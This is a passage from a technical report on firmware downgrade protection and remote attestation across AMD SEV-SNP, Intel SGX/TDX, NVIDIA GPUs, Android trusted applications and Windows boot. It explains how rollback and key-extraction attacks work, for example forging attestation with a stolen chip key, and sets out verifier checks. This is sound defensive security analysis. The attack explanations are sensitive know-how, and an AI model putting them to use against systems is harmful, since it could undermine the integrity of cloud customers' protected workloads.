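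AMD describes a narrower refusal that covers only SNP firmware. When the host asks the running SNP firmware to install a different image, the firmware compares the new image's release number and SVN with the committed values and returns an error if either is too low. AMD describes no matching check on the other components in its account of firmware updates and commits. Milan has no such check for the bootloader. Shen and Qin (2026) found in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an owner can still return it to an old version, so a commit on Milan records a minimum bootloader version but does not enforce it.

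A commit may also not survive a restart. A live update changes the running firmware but not the copy in flash, so in AMD's example the flash still holds 1.51.1 after the host has committed to 1.51.21. AMD's descriptions of the update process and of SNP_COMMIT do not specify where the chip stores the committed version, or whether the chip would block 1.51.1 from starting again. An operator can avoid accidentally restarting into the old release by writing the new one to flash before committing, but a hostile owner would deliberately keep the old one there.

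Even the documented refusal to downgrade depends on correct code. stack.watch's *AMD SEV Firmware Downgrade via Lock Bit Modification* (2026) lists a flaw that let a privileged attacker change a lock bit and downgrade the SEV firmware. AMD's newer firmware packages for Milan, Genoa and Turin are not affected.

### The case for a way back

Operators have good reasons to want the option of rolling back. *IoT Device Cybersecurity Capability Core Baseline* (NISTIR 8259A; Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2020) sets out the security features that NIST, the US standards institute, expects of connected devices. *Baseline Cybersecurity Capability* (Johnston, 2020) lists the ability of authorised parties to return software to an earlier version among the usual elements of a secure update process. NIST's *Software Update*, a related catalogue, includes limits on who may change or uninstall software, which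 is consistent with letting only authorised people roll back.

Rollback is also routine elsewhere in computing. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) points to file systems, databases and automated software release pipelines, all of which can restore an earlier state. When a bug appears after a release, an administrator rolls back the release. The paper argues that existing defences against rollback attacks record only a sequence of forward changes and cannot represent an authorised rollback. Cloud companies want firmware updates that don't interrupt customers, according to Kalra and Kaplan's 2025 conference talk, *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM*, which covers both installing and rolling back SEV firmware on a live machine.

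A company can safely let its administrator authorise rollbacks on its own servers. But when the chip owner is the suspected attacker, the administrator works for the attacker, so requiring only the administrator's approval for a rollback gives no protection.

Several parties could share the power to approve instead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a security processor that enforces agreed rules on an AI chip, with updates that need approval from *k* of *n* parties, such as three out of five. A rollback could need the same approval. The proposal also considers a guaranteed fallback version that users could always run, which would reassure them that future updates could not impose harsh new rules. But if someone finds a flaw in the fallback version, nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation, so users could keep running the flawed version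 indefinitely.

Operators can get most of what they need without reopening an old flaw. A trial period like AMD's lets them return to a single earlier version until they commit the new one. They can also move freely between releases that share an SVN, so they can go back from the faster version 5 to version 4. If a security fix causes trouble, the maker can add only that fix to the old, stable code and sign the result with the new SVN, which restores the old behaviour without lowering the minimum.

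This last remedy depends on the maker, who may take days that an operator can't spare during an outage, and may not do the work at all for an old product. That is a good reason to run a decent trial before raising the minimum version, but a weak one for leaving the old version installable indefinitely.

### Android phones whose numbers never rose

The opposite mistake is to publish fixes without raising the minimum version. In *Spill the TeA* (USENIX Security 2024), Busch, Mao and Payer measured how often this happens on Android phones. They examined trusted applications, which are protected programs that handle fingerprints, payments and copy-protected video. Chen and colleagues had downgraded programs of this kind in 2017. Trusted applications are stored in Android's ordinary file system, and the processor's protected area loads each one on demand, so each needs its own version counter.

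The sample covered the five most common Android vendors (Samsung, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Transsion), which together held more than 65% of the market. The researchers grouped each vendor's phones by the maker of the main chip, picked at least two phones from each group, and collected at least five firmware releases for each phone, spanning two years or more. That gave them 1,330 firmware images from 51 models, with 35,541 copies of 293 different applications. They then searched conference talks, research blogs and vendors' security bulletins for published flaws, confirmed 37 of them by hand, and looked for the flawed versions in the images.

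The study found 2,582 copies of applications with a known flaw. The counters had risen only 190 times, always on Samsung phones, and just 22 of those increases blocked a version with a known flaw. With the latest firmware installed, 29 of the 51 models would still load at least one flawed application. Those models would load 265 flawed applications in total, although the study's breakdown by platform adds up to 307.

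The figure of 29 probably understates the problem. Of the other 22 models, 16 belonged to groups where no counter had ever risen and the researchers knew of no flawed application, so they passed only because there was nothing to test them with. The remaining six were all Samsung models.

The causes varied. One of the protected systems, BeanPod, has no field for a rollback counter in its application format, so Xiaomi phones that use it could not have blocked old versions. Another, Kinibi, has a counter, but Oppo and Vivo never raised it in the sample. Samsung shipped two applications in the first Galaxy S21 firmware and later removed them, but the phone would still load the old copies because nobody had raised their counters.

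When an increase did block a flawed version, it came an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. On older Samsung phones with Kinibi, the increase typically arrived by the time Samsung published its advisory. On later phones that used Samsung's own chips and protected system, TEEGRIS, the average delay was 245 days. To confirm that the exposure was real, the researchers broke into two of the protected systems on fully updated phones.

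The study also found that raising the counter only after serious flaws helps attackers find those flaws. After fixing a critical flaw in the Galaxy A10's program for copy-protected video, Samsung raised that program's counter, but it did not do so on the Galaxy S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. Anyone who noticed the change on the A10 could infer that the program had a serious flaw and try the old version on the other phones. Busch and colleagues successfully attacked the S10 in this way.

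One answer is to raise the number on every affected product at the same time. Another is to raise it routinely, so that an increase reveals nothing, as Samsung began doing on the S21 and S22. Phones can do this because they often keep their counters in replay-protected flash, whereas a chip with a few dozen fuses would soon run out of them.

When the researchers reported their findings, Samsung replied that models released after the Galaxy S22 have rollback prevention for trusted applications. It could not extend the change to older phones because the update was too large and involved its internal infrastructure. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chip maker MediaTek had not replied by publication. The problem on older Samsung phones therefore ends when people replace them, which takes two and a half to three years according to the study's figures.

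From the Pixel 6 onwards, Google instead builds trusted applications into the phone's signed firmware image, and Android cannot load them separately. This gives up support for other companies' applications, but it removes the need for hundreds of separate counters that somebody has to remember to raise.

### Windows, where coverage and timing both failed

In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, presented Windows Downdate, a tool that used Windows' own update process to downgrade the system. Windows makes some update changes at the next restart, following a list of file operations. Leviev found that an attacker with administrator rights could substitute a list that made Windows replace current system files with older ones signed by Microsoft. The tool restored old versions of drivers, the operating system kernel, and the hypervisor and secure kernel, which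 are supposed to protect secrets even from an administrator. Afterwards Windows reported that the machine was fully up to date.

Secure Boot, which checks signatures when a PC starts, had a revocation list for programs that run early in startup, but no effective minimum version applied to the components that Leviev replaced, which had genuine signatures. Microsoft responded with a policy that blocks old versions of the most sensitive files, but at first administrators had to switch it on.

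In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows boot manager, the program that a PC's firmware starts first, but it delayed revoking the flawed copies. BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling by late 2022, carried one of those copies and installed it on fully patched machines. The security company ESET published an analysis of the malware in March 2023.

A second flaw, bitpixie, could leave the disk encryption key in memory where an attacker could read it. Microsoft had fixed it by January 2023, but at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2024, Thomas Lambertz started an up-to-date Windows 11 laptop with an old boot manager and decrypted its disk. The attack needs physical access and works against the common setup in which the disk unlocks without a PIN.

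Revocation was slow because it is a commit with large side effects. PC firmware has too little space to list every flawed boot manager, so Microsoft decided to revoke the 2011 certificate that had signed them all and to sign new boot managers under a 2023 certificate. Once a PC applies that revocation, old installation discs, recovery drives and network startup images no longer work with Secure Boot on, and reformatting the disk doesn't reverse it. Microsoft released the first revocations in May 2023 and the certificate revocation in April 2024, both for administrators to apply by hand. It also gave the boot manager an SVN and a minimum stored in the firmware, so that the next flaw would not require a new certificate.

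In its 2025 guidance, Microsoft still left the revocation to administrators. It promised not to begin automatic enforcement before January 2026, and to give at least six months' notice. The 2011 certificate was also due to expire in October 2026, but PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot manager, so a machine that has not received the revocation will keep accepting the old copies. The Windows version doesn't show whether a machine has received the revocation, so someone has to check the revocation list in its firmware.

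### What an auditor should check

An auditor first needs to know whether the protection is on. A menu setting is poor evidence, as the Lenovo owner discovered when switching one off made no difference. The fuses are better evidence, including any fuse that disables the check. The best evidence comes from trying to start an old signed release, with an SVN below the minimum, on a sample chip and seeing whether the chip refuses it. The auditor should try this both through the normal update command and by writing the old image directly to flash and cutting the power. If a chip passes only the first test, its owner can still downgrade it by writing to flash.

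The auditor should next list every piece of updatable firmware that the attestation report depends on and find the counter for each. A single missing counter can be enough for a downgrade attack, because an attacker will choose the weakest component. The auditor should also check which code compares each component's version with the minimum, and whether that code enforces the minimum or only records it, as with the bootloader on AMD's Milan. The list should include components that the maker has dropped if the chip would still load them.

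The auditor can then compare the history of the number with the history of the flaws. AMD makes this fairly easy, because its security bulletins give the lowest SVN that contains a fix. Three bulletins cover the SNP firmware on Milan: *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities*, a bulletin addressing a flaw in AMD's microcode, and *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. The table converts AMD's hexadecimal values to decimal.

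| Date of the fix | SNP firmware SVN |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | 20 |
| 13 December 2024 | 24 |
| 2 December 2025 | 29 |

AMD has raised the SVN by nine in two years. The committed SVN shows whether an operator has raised the machine's minimum version to match. If a Milan machine reports a current SVN of 29 and a committed SVN of 24, it is running the fix from December 2025, but its owner can still go back to firmware without the fix.

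The SNP firmware's SVN occupies bits 48 to 55 of the TCB version on Milan and Genoa, but bits 24 to 31 on Turin. A tool written for Milan would therefore read unused bits on Turin.

An SVN that has not changed for years can mean that the maker found no security flaws, or that it fixed them without raising the SVN. The maker's advisories for the same period will usually show which. If they describe security fixes, every chip with that firmware will still accept the flawed versions, whatever value its fuses hold, because the flawed and fixed versions have the same SVN.

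## Tying the attestation key to the firmware version

A minimum version protects nobody if the owner never raises it, or if the chip records it without enforcing it. The alternative is to let old firmware run but give it a different signing key from newer firmware. Intel's processors did this by 2016. AMD's first server processors did not, and the 2019 attack on them showed the danger of letting old and new firmware share a key.

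### One key for the life of the chip

The firmware of a first-generation EPYC processor computed the chip's identity key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), from a secret in the fuses. AMD certified the CEK, which certified a platform key that the firmware generated. The platform key certified a channel key, which the chip used to set up an encrypted connection with a customer.

To extract the CEK, Buhren and colleagues first installed an old release of the security processor's operating system, which had a flaw in how it checked signatures. The flaw let them load an altered copy of the SEV firmware, the program that manages encrypted virtual machines. This copy could read and write all of the security processor's memory, including the private CEK.

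A cloud host with a stolen CEK can charge for memory encryption on a machine that doesn't even have the feature:

1. The host generates its own platform key and channel key, then signs the platform key with the stolen CEK.
2. The customer downloads AMD's certificate for the chip that the CEK came from and checks the chain of signatures. They are all valid.
3. The customer sends the virtual machine's starting image, which contains no secrets, and expects a hash of it in return as proof that genuine firmware loaded it unchanged. The host computes the hash itself.
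4. The customer sends the key to the virtual machine's encrypted disk. The host has the private half of the channel key, so it can read the disk key.

The virtual machine then runs normally in unencrypted memory, and the customer cannot tell that the memory is unencrypted. The chip that the key came from can be anywhere.

The researchers also attacked a virtual machine on a real EPYC host. They altered the SEV firmware to ignore the customer's ban on debugging, then used AMD's debugging commands to read the virtual machine's memory. This attack requires flawed firmware on the host running the customer's virtual machine, so blocking downgrades would stop it on a patched machine.

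### Why no update could repair it

The flawed and fixed firmware computed the same CEK, so a valid signature identified the chip but not its firmware. An attacker who had briefly run the flawed release could afterwards claim to be running any later one.

A firmware update could not have switched the chip to a safe new key, because the owner could reinstall the flawed release, read the fuse secret and compute the new key from it. Revoking the key that signed the old releases would have blocked those releases, but any CEK an attacker had already extracted would have remained valid.

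The version number that customers received did not help either, because anyone with the CEK could send any value. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP calls the number "self-reported". More fields would not have fixed this, since the same key would have authenticated them all.

AMD could still revoke the certificates of individual chips, and Buhren and colleagues gave it the three extracted keys for that purpose. But AMD could do this only for keys it knew had leaked. Revoking the certificate of every first-generation chip would have dealt with the unknown leaks, but it would have ended attestation on those chips, which had no other key. The researchers concluded that software alone could not fix the problem.

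One proposal for future chips is to derive the signing key partly from the firmware version. The boot ROM would combine the fuse secret with the version of the security processor's operating system and pass on only the result. The operating system would combine that result with the SEV firmware's version, and the SEV firmware would compute the signing key from the output. The hardware would have to block access to the fuse secret after the boot ROM had read it. Otherwise, flawed firmware could repeat the calculation with a higher version number.

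### AMD's chain of hashes

SEV-SNP signs its reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). As in the researchers' proposal, the key depends on both the chip and its firmware versions. AMD's method also lets newer firmware compute the keys of older firmware, but not the reverse.

This works because a hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. AMD uses SHA-384, whose output is 48 bytes long, the same length as the root secret.

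Suppose the highest possible SVN is 7, and call the root secret S7. Hashing S7 gives S6, hashing S6 gives S5, and so on down to S0. At startup, the boot ROM reads the SVN in the signed header of the firmware it is about to run. It hashes the root secret once for each step from 7 down to that SVN, gives the firmware the result, and locks the root secret so that later code cannot read it.

| Firmware's SVN | Hashes by the boot ROM | Value the firmware receives | Versions it can sign as |
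|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | S7 | 0 to 7 |
| 4 | 3 | S4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 5 | S2 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 | 7 | S0 | 0 |

If a chip is running SVN 4 firmware and an attacker reinstalls a flawed SVN 2 release, the boot ROM hashes the root secret five times and passes on S2. The attacker uses the flaw to read S2, then hashes it to get S1 and S0. To sign as SVN 4, the attacker would need S4. Genuine SVN 4 firmware can hash S4 twice to get S2, but there is no known practical way to work back from S2 to S4, and a 48-byte value has 2^384 possibilities, far too many to guess.

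The attacker cannot simply change the old firmware's SVN to 4, because the maker's signature covers the header.

If SVN 4 also turns out to have a flaw, an attacker can extract S4 and sign as any version from 0 to 4. But the maker can then release firmware with SVN 5, and a chip running it can again produce signatures that the attacker cannot forge. A first-generation EPYC chip could not recover this way. The chain also does not use up fuses as the SVN rises, and it works even if the owner never commits a release.

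AMD's real chain runs from 255 to 0. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reconstructed the calculation by analysing firmware from a Milan processor. For a component with SVN *v*, the chip hashes the secret 255 − *v* times. AMD's December 2025 fix for Milan's SNP firmware has SVN 29, so that component requires 226 hashes. After the last component, a standard key derivation function turns the result into an ordinary private signing key.

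According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the company's certificate service accepts SVNs up to 255 for microcode but only up to 127 for every other component. The SVN of Milan's SNP firmware rose by nine in two years, and at that rate it would take about 22 more years to reach 127.

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that someone who knows the VCEK for one version cannot compute it for any other. This holds for someone who has only the finished signing key, because the last derivation step is also one-way. But an attacker who can run code inside the firmware can read the chain values used to make the key and use them to compute the keys for older versions too.

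*One Glitch to Rule Them All* found that the boot ROM derives a 32-byte secret for the old CEK and a separate 48-byte secret for the VCEK. The boot ROM passes on the CEK secret unchanged but hashes the VCEK secret before any other code receives it. If the VCEK were based on the CEK secret, the scheme would fail, because the firmware can still read that secret. AMD's white paper could also mislead readers about this, because it describes the VCEK as a combination of firmware versions and "a fused secret called the Chip Endorsement Key".

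Newer chips keep the CEK so that they can run virtual machines built for the older schemes, according to Shen and Qin. A customer running such a virtual machine on a newer chip still depends on a key that never changes.

AMD also offers versioned keys to cloud companies that don't want to use each chip's own VCEK. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key Certificate Definition* calls the chains behind these keys "hash sticks". Shen and Qin write that the VCEK protects such a key on its way to the chip, so the company's key is no safer than the VCEK.

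### One chain for each component

The VCEK has to reflect the SVN of every component in the TCB version. On Milan, the calculation covers the bootloader, then the SEV firmware, then the microcode. The format also has a field for the security processor's operating system, but in the firmware that *One Glitch to Rule Them All* examined, a single program did both jobs and that field was always zero.

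The boot ROM hashes the root secret down to the bootloader's SVN. It then puts eight zero bytes in front of the result and hashes it once more to get the starting value of the next chain. The bootloader hashes that value down to the SEV firmware's SVN, and the SEV firmware does the same for the microcode.

The zero bytes keep the three chains separate, so different combinations of SVNs lead to different keys. Without them, the chains would form one long chain, and only the total number of hashes would matter. With a maximum SVN of 7, a chip with bootloader 4 and SEV firmware 2 would need 3 + 5 = 8 hashes. A chip with bootloader 2 and SEV firmware 4 would also need 5 + 3 = 8, so both would have the same key.

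AMD wants newer firmware to be able to sign as an older version of any component. The value at the end of the last chain allows this only for microcode, so the boot ROM also gives the bootloader the value one step below the bootloader's SVN. The bootloader then passes that value to the SEV firmware.

Anyone who has this extra value can continue the calculation with any SVNs for the later components. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* gives the example of a valid key that combines an outdated operating system with SVN 255 for the SEV firmware and the microcode. The paper does not classify this as a vulnerability. The outdated component has more privileges than the others, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in it might obtain the same secret anyway.

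That reasoning is sound only if the verifier rejects the outdated component. Suppose the newest bootloader has SVN 4, and SEV firmware 2 has a flaw. An attacker starts the chip with bootloader 4 and SEV firmware 2, then uses the flaw to read the value for bootloader 3. The attacker can use this value to compute a valid key for bootloader 3 with SEV firmware 7, a combination the chip has never run. A verifier that requires recent SEV firmware but still accepts bootloader 3 would trust the forged report. The SEV firmware's SVN is therefore reliable only if the verifier also requires the newest bootloader.

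### Intel's keys and certificates

Intel has two comparable technologies. SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, from the rest of the computer, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Anati's 2016 Intel slides, *TEE*, describe how SGX handles a security fix. The processor uses a one-way function to derive keys from a root key and each component's security version number (SVN). Firmware with a newer SVN can obtain the older sealing keys, which enclaves use to encrypt data for storage, but older firmware cannot obtain the newer keys.

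According to Intel's developer manual, most SGX keys also depend on the firmware version, and each enclave has its own security version number (SVN). A developer can therefore fix a bug in an enclave and raise its SVN so that the flawed release cannot read newly stored data.

AMD's chain produces the key that signs attestation reports, but in the Intel design that Anati describes, the versioned key only proves the processor's identity to Intel. After a fix, the processor derives a new provisioning key, uses it to authenticate to Intel's server, and registers a new attestation key. Outdated firmware cannot derive the new provisioning key, so it cannot register as if it had the fix. The attestation keys are also anonymous, so a verifier can check that a genuine processor signed a report without learning which one.

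Intel now also issues ordinary certificates for Provisioning Certification Keys. Its certification service chooses the certificate according to the processor's patch level, which Intel defines by the SVNs of the processor and of the enclave that handles the key. When Intel fixes a flaw in the trusted firmware, it begins a process called TCB recovery and issues new certificates and new reference data for verifiers. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists three rounds between May 2025 and February 2026. The latest, number 21, applied only to TDX.

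Changing keys along with the firmware can interrupt work. An operating system can load some microcode fixes for SGX while the computer is running, but attestation doesn't reflect them until the operator shuts down every enclave, runs the EUPDATESVN instruction and starts the enclaves again. Other fixes require new startup firmware and a restart.

Mistakes in the maker's records can also create work for infrastructure providers. In the May 2025 round, Intel's service gave some processors its best rating only if they had new startup firmware, although microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. When Intel announced the correction, it told infrastructure providers to obtain new certificates.

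Issuing a certificate for each version also affects who holds a chip's secrets. The maker needs the public key for a version that the chip may never have run, and usually has to compute it from the chip's secret. For servers with several processors, Intel stores the platform's root keys when the operator registers the machine and derives later public keys from them. It also offers to delete the root keys after deriving a single key.

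AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request and does not store it. The ranges that its service accepts allow more than 500 million combinations of SVNs for one Milan chip, so AMD presumably keeps a secret for each chip and computes the public keys when it needs them. This changes little for cloud customers, who already trust AMD, but a verifier that distrusts AMD has to consider that the company, or someone who broke into its servers, could sign as any of its chips.

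### Keys that depend on the code itself

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard, and CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra both derive keys from a hash of the firmware's code instead of its version number. The boot ROM combines the hash with the root secret, locks the secret and passes on only the result. Shen and Qin point out that DICE and AMD's design both aim to keep the root secret inside the boot ROM.

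With DICE, changing a single bit of the code changes the key, even if the maker forgets to raise the SVN or has no higher number left. When the SVN stays the same, AMD's chain gives the flawed and fixed releases the same key, so a verifier cannot tell them apart by their signatures.

DICE also lets the chip certify its own new keys. The maker certifies one permanent identity key at the factory, and the boot code uses that key to sign a certificate for the current firmware's key that includes the firmware's hash. The maker doesn't need to issue a certificate for each update or keep a copy of the root secret.

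The drawback is that a hash doesn't show whether one release is newer than another, so the verifier needs an up-to-date list of approved releases. Even an update that only improves speed changes the key and needs a new entry on the list. New firmware also cannot compute the old release's keys, so any data the old firmware encrypted with its own key becomes inaccessible unless someone re-encrypts it before the update.

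With DICE, the verifier still has to check the lower layers, starting with the lowest, as it does with AMD's mixed versions. If each layer certifies the next, an attacker who controls the bootloader can certify a false hash for everything above it.

| Scheme | What the key depends on | Can newer firmware obtain older keys? | Who certifies the key after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's CEK | The chip | All versions share one key | Nobody, since the key stays the same |
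| AMD's VCEK | The chip and its SVNs | Yes | AMD |
| Intel's SGX and TDX | The chip and its SVNs | Yes, for stored data | Intel |
| DICE | The chip and a hash of its code | No | The chip |

### Running an old version honestly

With any of these versioned schemes, an owner can run an old release and still produce valid reports, as long as the reports give the version accurately. An operator whose software fails on the latest firmware can stay on the previous release and work with verifiers that still accept it.

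AMD and Intel also let newer firmware use older keys so that data encrypted before an update stays readable afterward. On an AMD chip, a virtual machine can request a key from the security processor that is tied to that chip and its TCB version, then use it to encrypt a disk. AMD's firmware specification allows the chip to compute the VCEK for any TCB version up to the current one, so that secrets can move from an old version to a new one.

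But if the old release has a flaw that exposes its key, its reports are no longer useful as evidence. In the example with a maximum SVN of 7, a report signed as SVN 2 might come from a chip running SVN 2, a chip running SVN 4 and reporting a lower version, or a laptop to which an attacker has copied S2. All three signatures would be valid, so the verifier could not tell them apart. If the flaw in SVN 2 only let an attacker crash the chip, its key would still be safe and the verifier could still trust the report.

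Versioned keys therefore let a chip run old firmware but prevent it from signing as a newer version, provided the root secret stays secret. Anyone who learns the root secret can do the boot ROM's calculation for any version, including unreleased ones. No update can then restore trust in the chip, as with a first-generation EPYC whose CEK has leaked. Researchers recovered Milan's root secret by disturbing the chip's supply voltage in 2021 and by using only software in 2026. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that security researcher Mark Ermolov also read a root key from an Intel processor.

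## Setting the lowest version a verifier will accept

With versioned keys, the verifier decides which versions to accept. If it still accepts SVN 1 after SVN 2 has fixed a flaw, the owner can keep running the flawed version 3 and report it truthfully.

Customers can ask someone else, such as Intel or a cloud company, to run the checks, but they still have to decide which versions to accept. Google tells customers in a report on Intel's TDX that they "must ultimately own that decision".

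### One check, from challenge to decision

Suppose a customer wants to send a secret to a virtual machine on an AMD Milan server, and insists on the SNP firmware fix of December 2025, which has SVN 29. The check runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the virtual machine a random number that it has never used before. The virtual machine passes the number to the security processor, which includes it in the report.
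2. The verifier confirms that the report contains this number. An owner who saved a report while the machine was running good firmware cannot reuse it, because the saved report contains a different number.
3. The verifier gets the certificate for the key that signed the report. It follows the chain of signatures up to AMD's root key and checks that AMD has not revoked any certificate along the way.
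4. The verifier checks the report's signature with the public key in the certificate.
5. The verifier reads the SVNs in the certificate and confirms that they match the reported TCB version.
6. The verifier compares each SVN with its own minimum. It also checks the committed version, the machine's settings and the hash of the virtual machine's starting image.
7. The verifier accepts the machine, refuses it, or accepts it only for less sensitive work.

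Step 5 is easy to leave out. An attacker who has extracted a key for SNP firmware SVN 20 can write 29 in the report, sign it with the old key and attach AMD's genuine certificate for SVN 20. The chain and the signature are both valid, so the verifier can detect the false SVN only by comparing it with the one in the certificate.

Step 6 has to compare the components one at a time. AMD packs the SVNs into a single 64-bit number, with one byte for each component. Glaze (2024), in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report*, warns that ordering versions by this whole number allows downgrade attacks. Suppose the microcode's byte is the most significant, and the verifier requires microcode 5 and SNP firmware 29. A machine with microcode 6 and SNP firmware 20 has the larger number, so it would pass a whole-number check even though its SNP firmware lacks the fix.

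A passed check applies only to the moment it was made, and the owner could restart the machine an hour later. The verifier should therefore repeat the check before it releases another secret.

### What the key backs and what the firmware states

The signature shows that nobody has changed the report since it was signed, but not that its contents were true. In an AMD report, the key confirms only the chip's identity and the reported TCB version, because the key AMD calculates depends on both. The firmware fills in all the other fields, and an attacker who holds a key can fill them in too.

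| Item in the report | Does the key back it? | What can an attacker with a stolen key write? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Yes | Only the chip that the key came from |
| Reported TCB version | Yes | Only versions whose keys the attacker has or can compute |
| Current, committed and launch TCB versions | No | Anything |
| Platform settings | No | Anything |
| Hash of the virtual machine's starting image | No | Anything |
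| The verifier's random number | No, but the verifier knows the right value | The right value, if the attacker signs after the challenge |

The verifier should first check the reported version, including the bootloader's security version number (SVN), and trust the rest of the report only if no known flaw exposes the key for that version.

If the machine uses a key that AMD issued to a cloud company, the chip's identity lacks this backing. Glaze's draft identifies such reports by the company instead of the chip.

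A low reported version doesn't prove that the chip is running old firmware. An operator might lower the reported version with SNP_SET_CONFIG, a command described in the Linux kernel documentation, while waiting for new certificates. If the operator then forgot to raise it again, the machine would fail the check even though its firmware was fully patched.

### Intel's list of versions

Intel publishes a signed file called TCB Info for each type of processor. The file contains an ordered list of SVN combinations and gives a status for each. The certificate for the chip's key contains 16 component SVNs, plus one for the enclave that handles the key. Intel tells verifiers to read down the list to the first entry that the chip equals or exceeds in all 17 numbers, and to apply that entry's status to the chip. If no entry fits, Intel does not support the chip's combination.

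The best status is UpToDate. SWHardeningNeeded means the firmware is current but the customer's own software must change to close a flaw. ConfigurationNeeded means the machine's hardware settings must change, and another status covers machines that need both changes. OutOfDate means the machine lacks a fix, and a variant covers machines that also need new settings.

A verifier that accepts only UpToDate chips would turn away much of the cloud after every fix. Intel's *Platform TCB* gives sample rules for more tolerant customers of Intel Trust Authority, the company's own verification service. One sets an earliest date for the chip's TCB level. Another accepts a chip with an outdated level until seven months after that level's date. The others either accept a chip only if all the security advisories that apply to it are on an allowed list, or reject it if any are on a prohibited list.

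The time a machine has to install a new fix varies, because the seven months run from the date of the level the chip has rather than from the release of the fix it lacks. Intel dates a level by its publication, and moves the date forward at the next round if the machine needs no change. A machine that met the requirements of 12 August 2025 but not those of 10 February 2026 would have passed until 12 March, 30 days after the new fixes came out. A machine that met the requirements of 13 May 2025 but not those of 12 August would have had 123 days. A rule that counts from the release of the missing fix would give both machines the same number of days.

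Intel's newest files also give no positive status to any processor past the end of its servicing life, whatever firmware it runs. Intel no longer assesses these processors for flaws.

### Several valid files at once

Intel keeps more than one set of rules in force. A verifier that requests the "early" file gets the new rules at about the time Intel discloses the flaws, while one that requests the "standard" file, or does not specify, gets them 12 months later, according to Scott_R_Intel's support forum notice *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

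Intel's schedule adds the TDX fixes disclosed on 10 February 2026 to the default file on 10 February 2027. In early December 2026, a verifier that uses the default file can still accept a machine without these fixes as up to date. Intel Trust Authority applies new rules immediately, so it can classify the same machine as out of date.

Beekman (2025) explains in *Act now* how a dishonest host could exploit the overlap. Intel's signatures on the older and newer files were both valid, so a verifier that relied only on those signatures could not determine which file was newer. The host could send the older file with its report. This mattered little while the files were at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to as much as six months with the March 2024 round and to 12 months with the November 2024 round. Beekman's company, Fortanix, raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

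Intel responded in April 2025 by publishing a signed list of evaluation numbers. Each file contains one of these numbers, which goes up by one with every round of fixes. A verifier can now look up the latest number and refuse any file whose number is too low. It can also request a file by number. If the default file has number 20 and the early file has 21, Intel's server supplies either one, but it answers a request for 19 with "410 Gone" and a request for 22 with "404 Not Found".

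Despite the server's refusal, a host can supply a saved copy of file 19 until that copy expires, so the verifier itself has to check the number.

### AMD's certificates and NVIDIA's manifests

AMD leaves more of the judgement to the verifier. Its certificate service also issues certificates for old firmware versions, so a valid certificate establishes which version the key belongs to but not whether that version is safe. A verifier has to take its minimum version from AMD's security bulletins and update it whenever a new bulletin comes out.

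NVIDIA provides three services for verifying attestation. The first supplies signed reference manifests, which list the expected measurements for each release. The second reports whether a certificate has been revoked. The third can run the whole check and return a signed result.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what that result covers. The verifier checks the random number, the certificate chain and the signature, and confirms that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. It then fetches one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card), verifies their signatures and compares their measurements with those in the report. The result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off.

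The verifier picks the manifest for the version the processor reports, so old firmware can match its own old manifest. A match shows that the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release, but not that it is recent. According to IETF notes on the service, the catalogue in April 2025 still included driver 535.104.05, from an older series than the 550 drivers. To keep out an old release, either the verifier has to set a minimum version or NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate behind the manifest.

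A verifier that sets a minimum version must compare the parts of the version as numbers. A plain text comparison puts driver 550.90.12 after 550.127.05, because 9 comes after 1, so it would accept the older driver when the minimum is 550.127.05. VBIOS versions, such as 96.00.9F.00.01, are in hexadecimal.

NVIDIA's revocation service returns a status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", with a reason for any revocation. One reason is "certificate hold", which the general standard for certificates defines as a suspension that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA's verifier adds a warning to the result when a certificate is on hold, and the acceptance policy has to specify what happens next. Refusing every such certificate may shut out honest owners while NVIDIA investigates a problem, but ignoring the warning lets a hostile owner carry on in the meantime. A sensible middle course is to keep existing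 work running but withhold new secrets.

Revocation matters more for the processor's certificate than for the manifests. In a sample result from Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority can also check NVIDIA processors, the manifests' certificates expire in late 2027, but the processor's certificate is valid until the end of 9999, so if that certificate's key leaks, only revocation can end its use.

### A common format

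A verifier that checks AMD processors, NVIDIA accelerators and several kinds of network card needs different software for each maker's files. The IETF is developing a common format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM). A CoRIM file, which the component's maker can sign, links a description of the component to the measurements the maker expects.

CoRIM adoption was limited in April 2025. NVIDIA used it only for the ConnectX-7, a network card, and used an older format called SWID for everything else. According to the IETF notes, the file for one ConnectX-7 release contains five measurements but identifies the component only by its maker, NVIDIA, so software cannot sort such entries by product.

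Glaze's draft fits AMD's reports into CoRIM, with separate fields for the current, committed, launch and reported TCB versions. A later draft, *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), explains that the format carries reference values and is not meant to encode complex decisions about what to accept. A verifier that uses CoRIM still has to choose its own minimum versions and grace periods.

### Choosing a grace period

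A grace period is the time between the release of a fix and the day the verifier starts to require it. Intel's first attestation service for SGX applied the same period to everybody. Some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one, and some none at all, so Intel now lets each verifier set its own.

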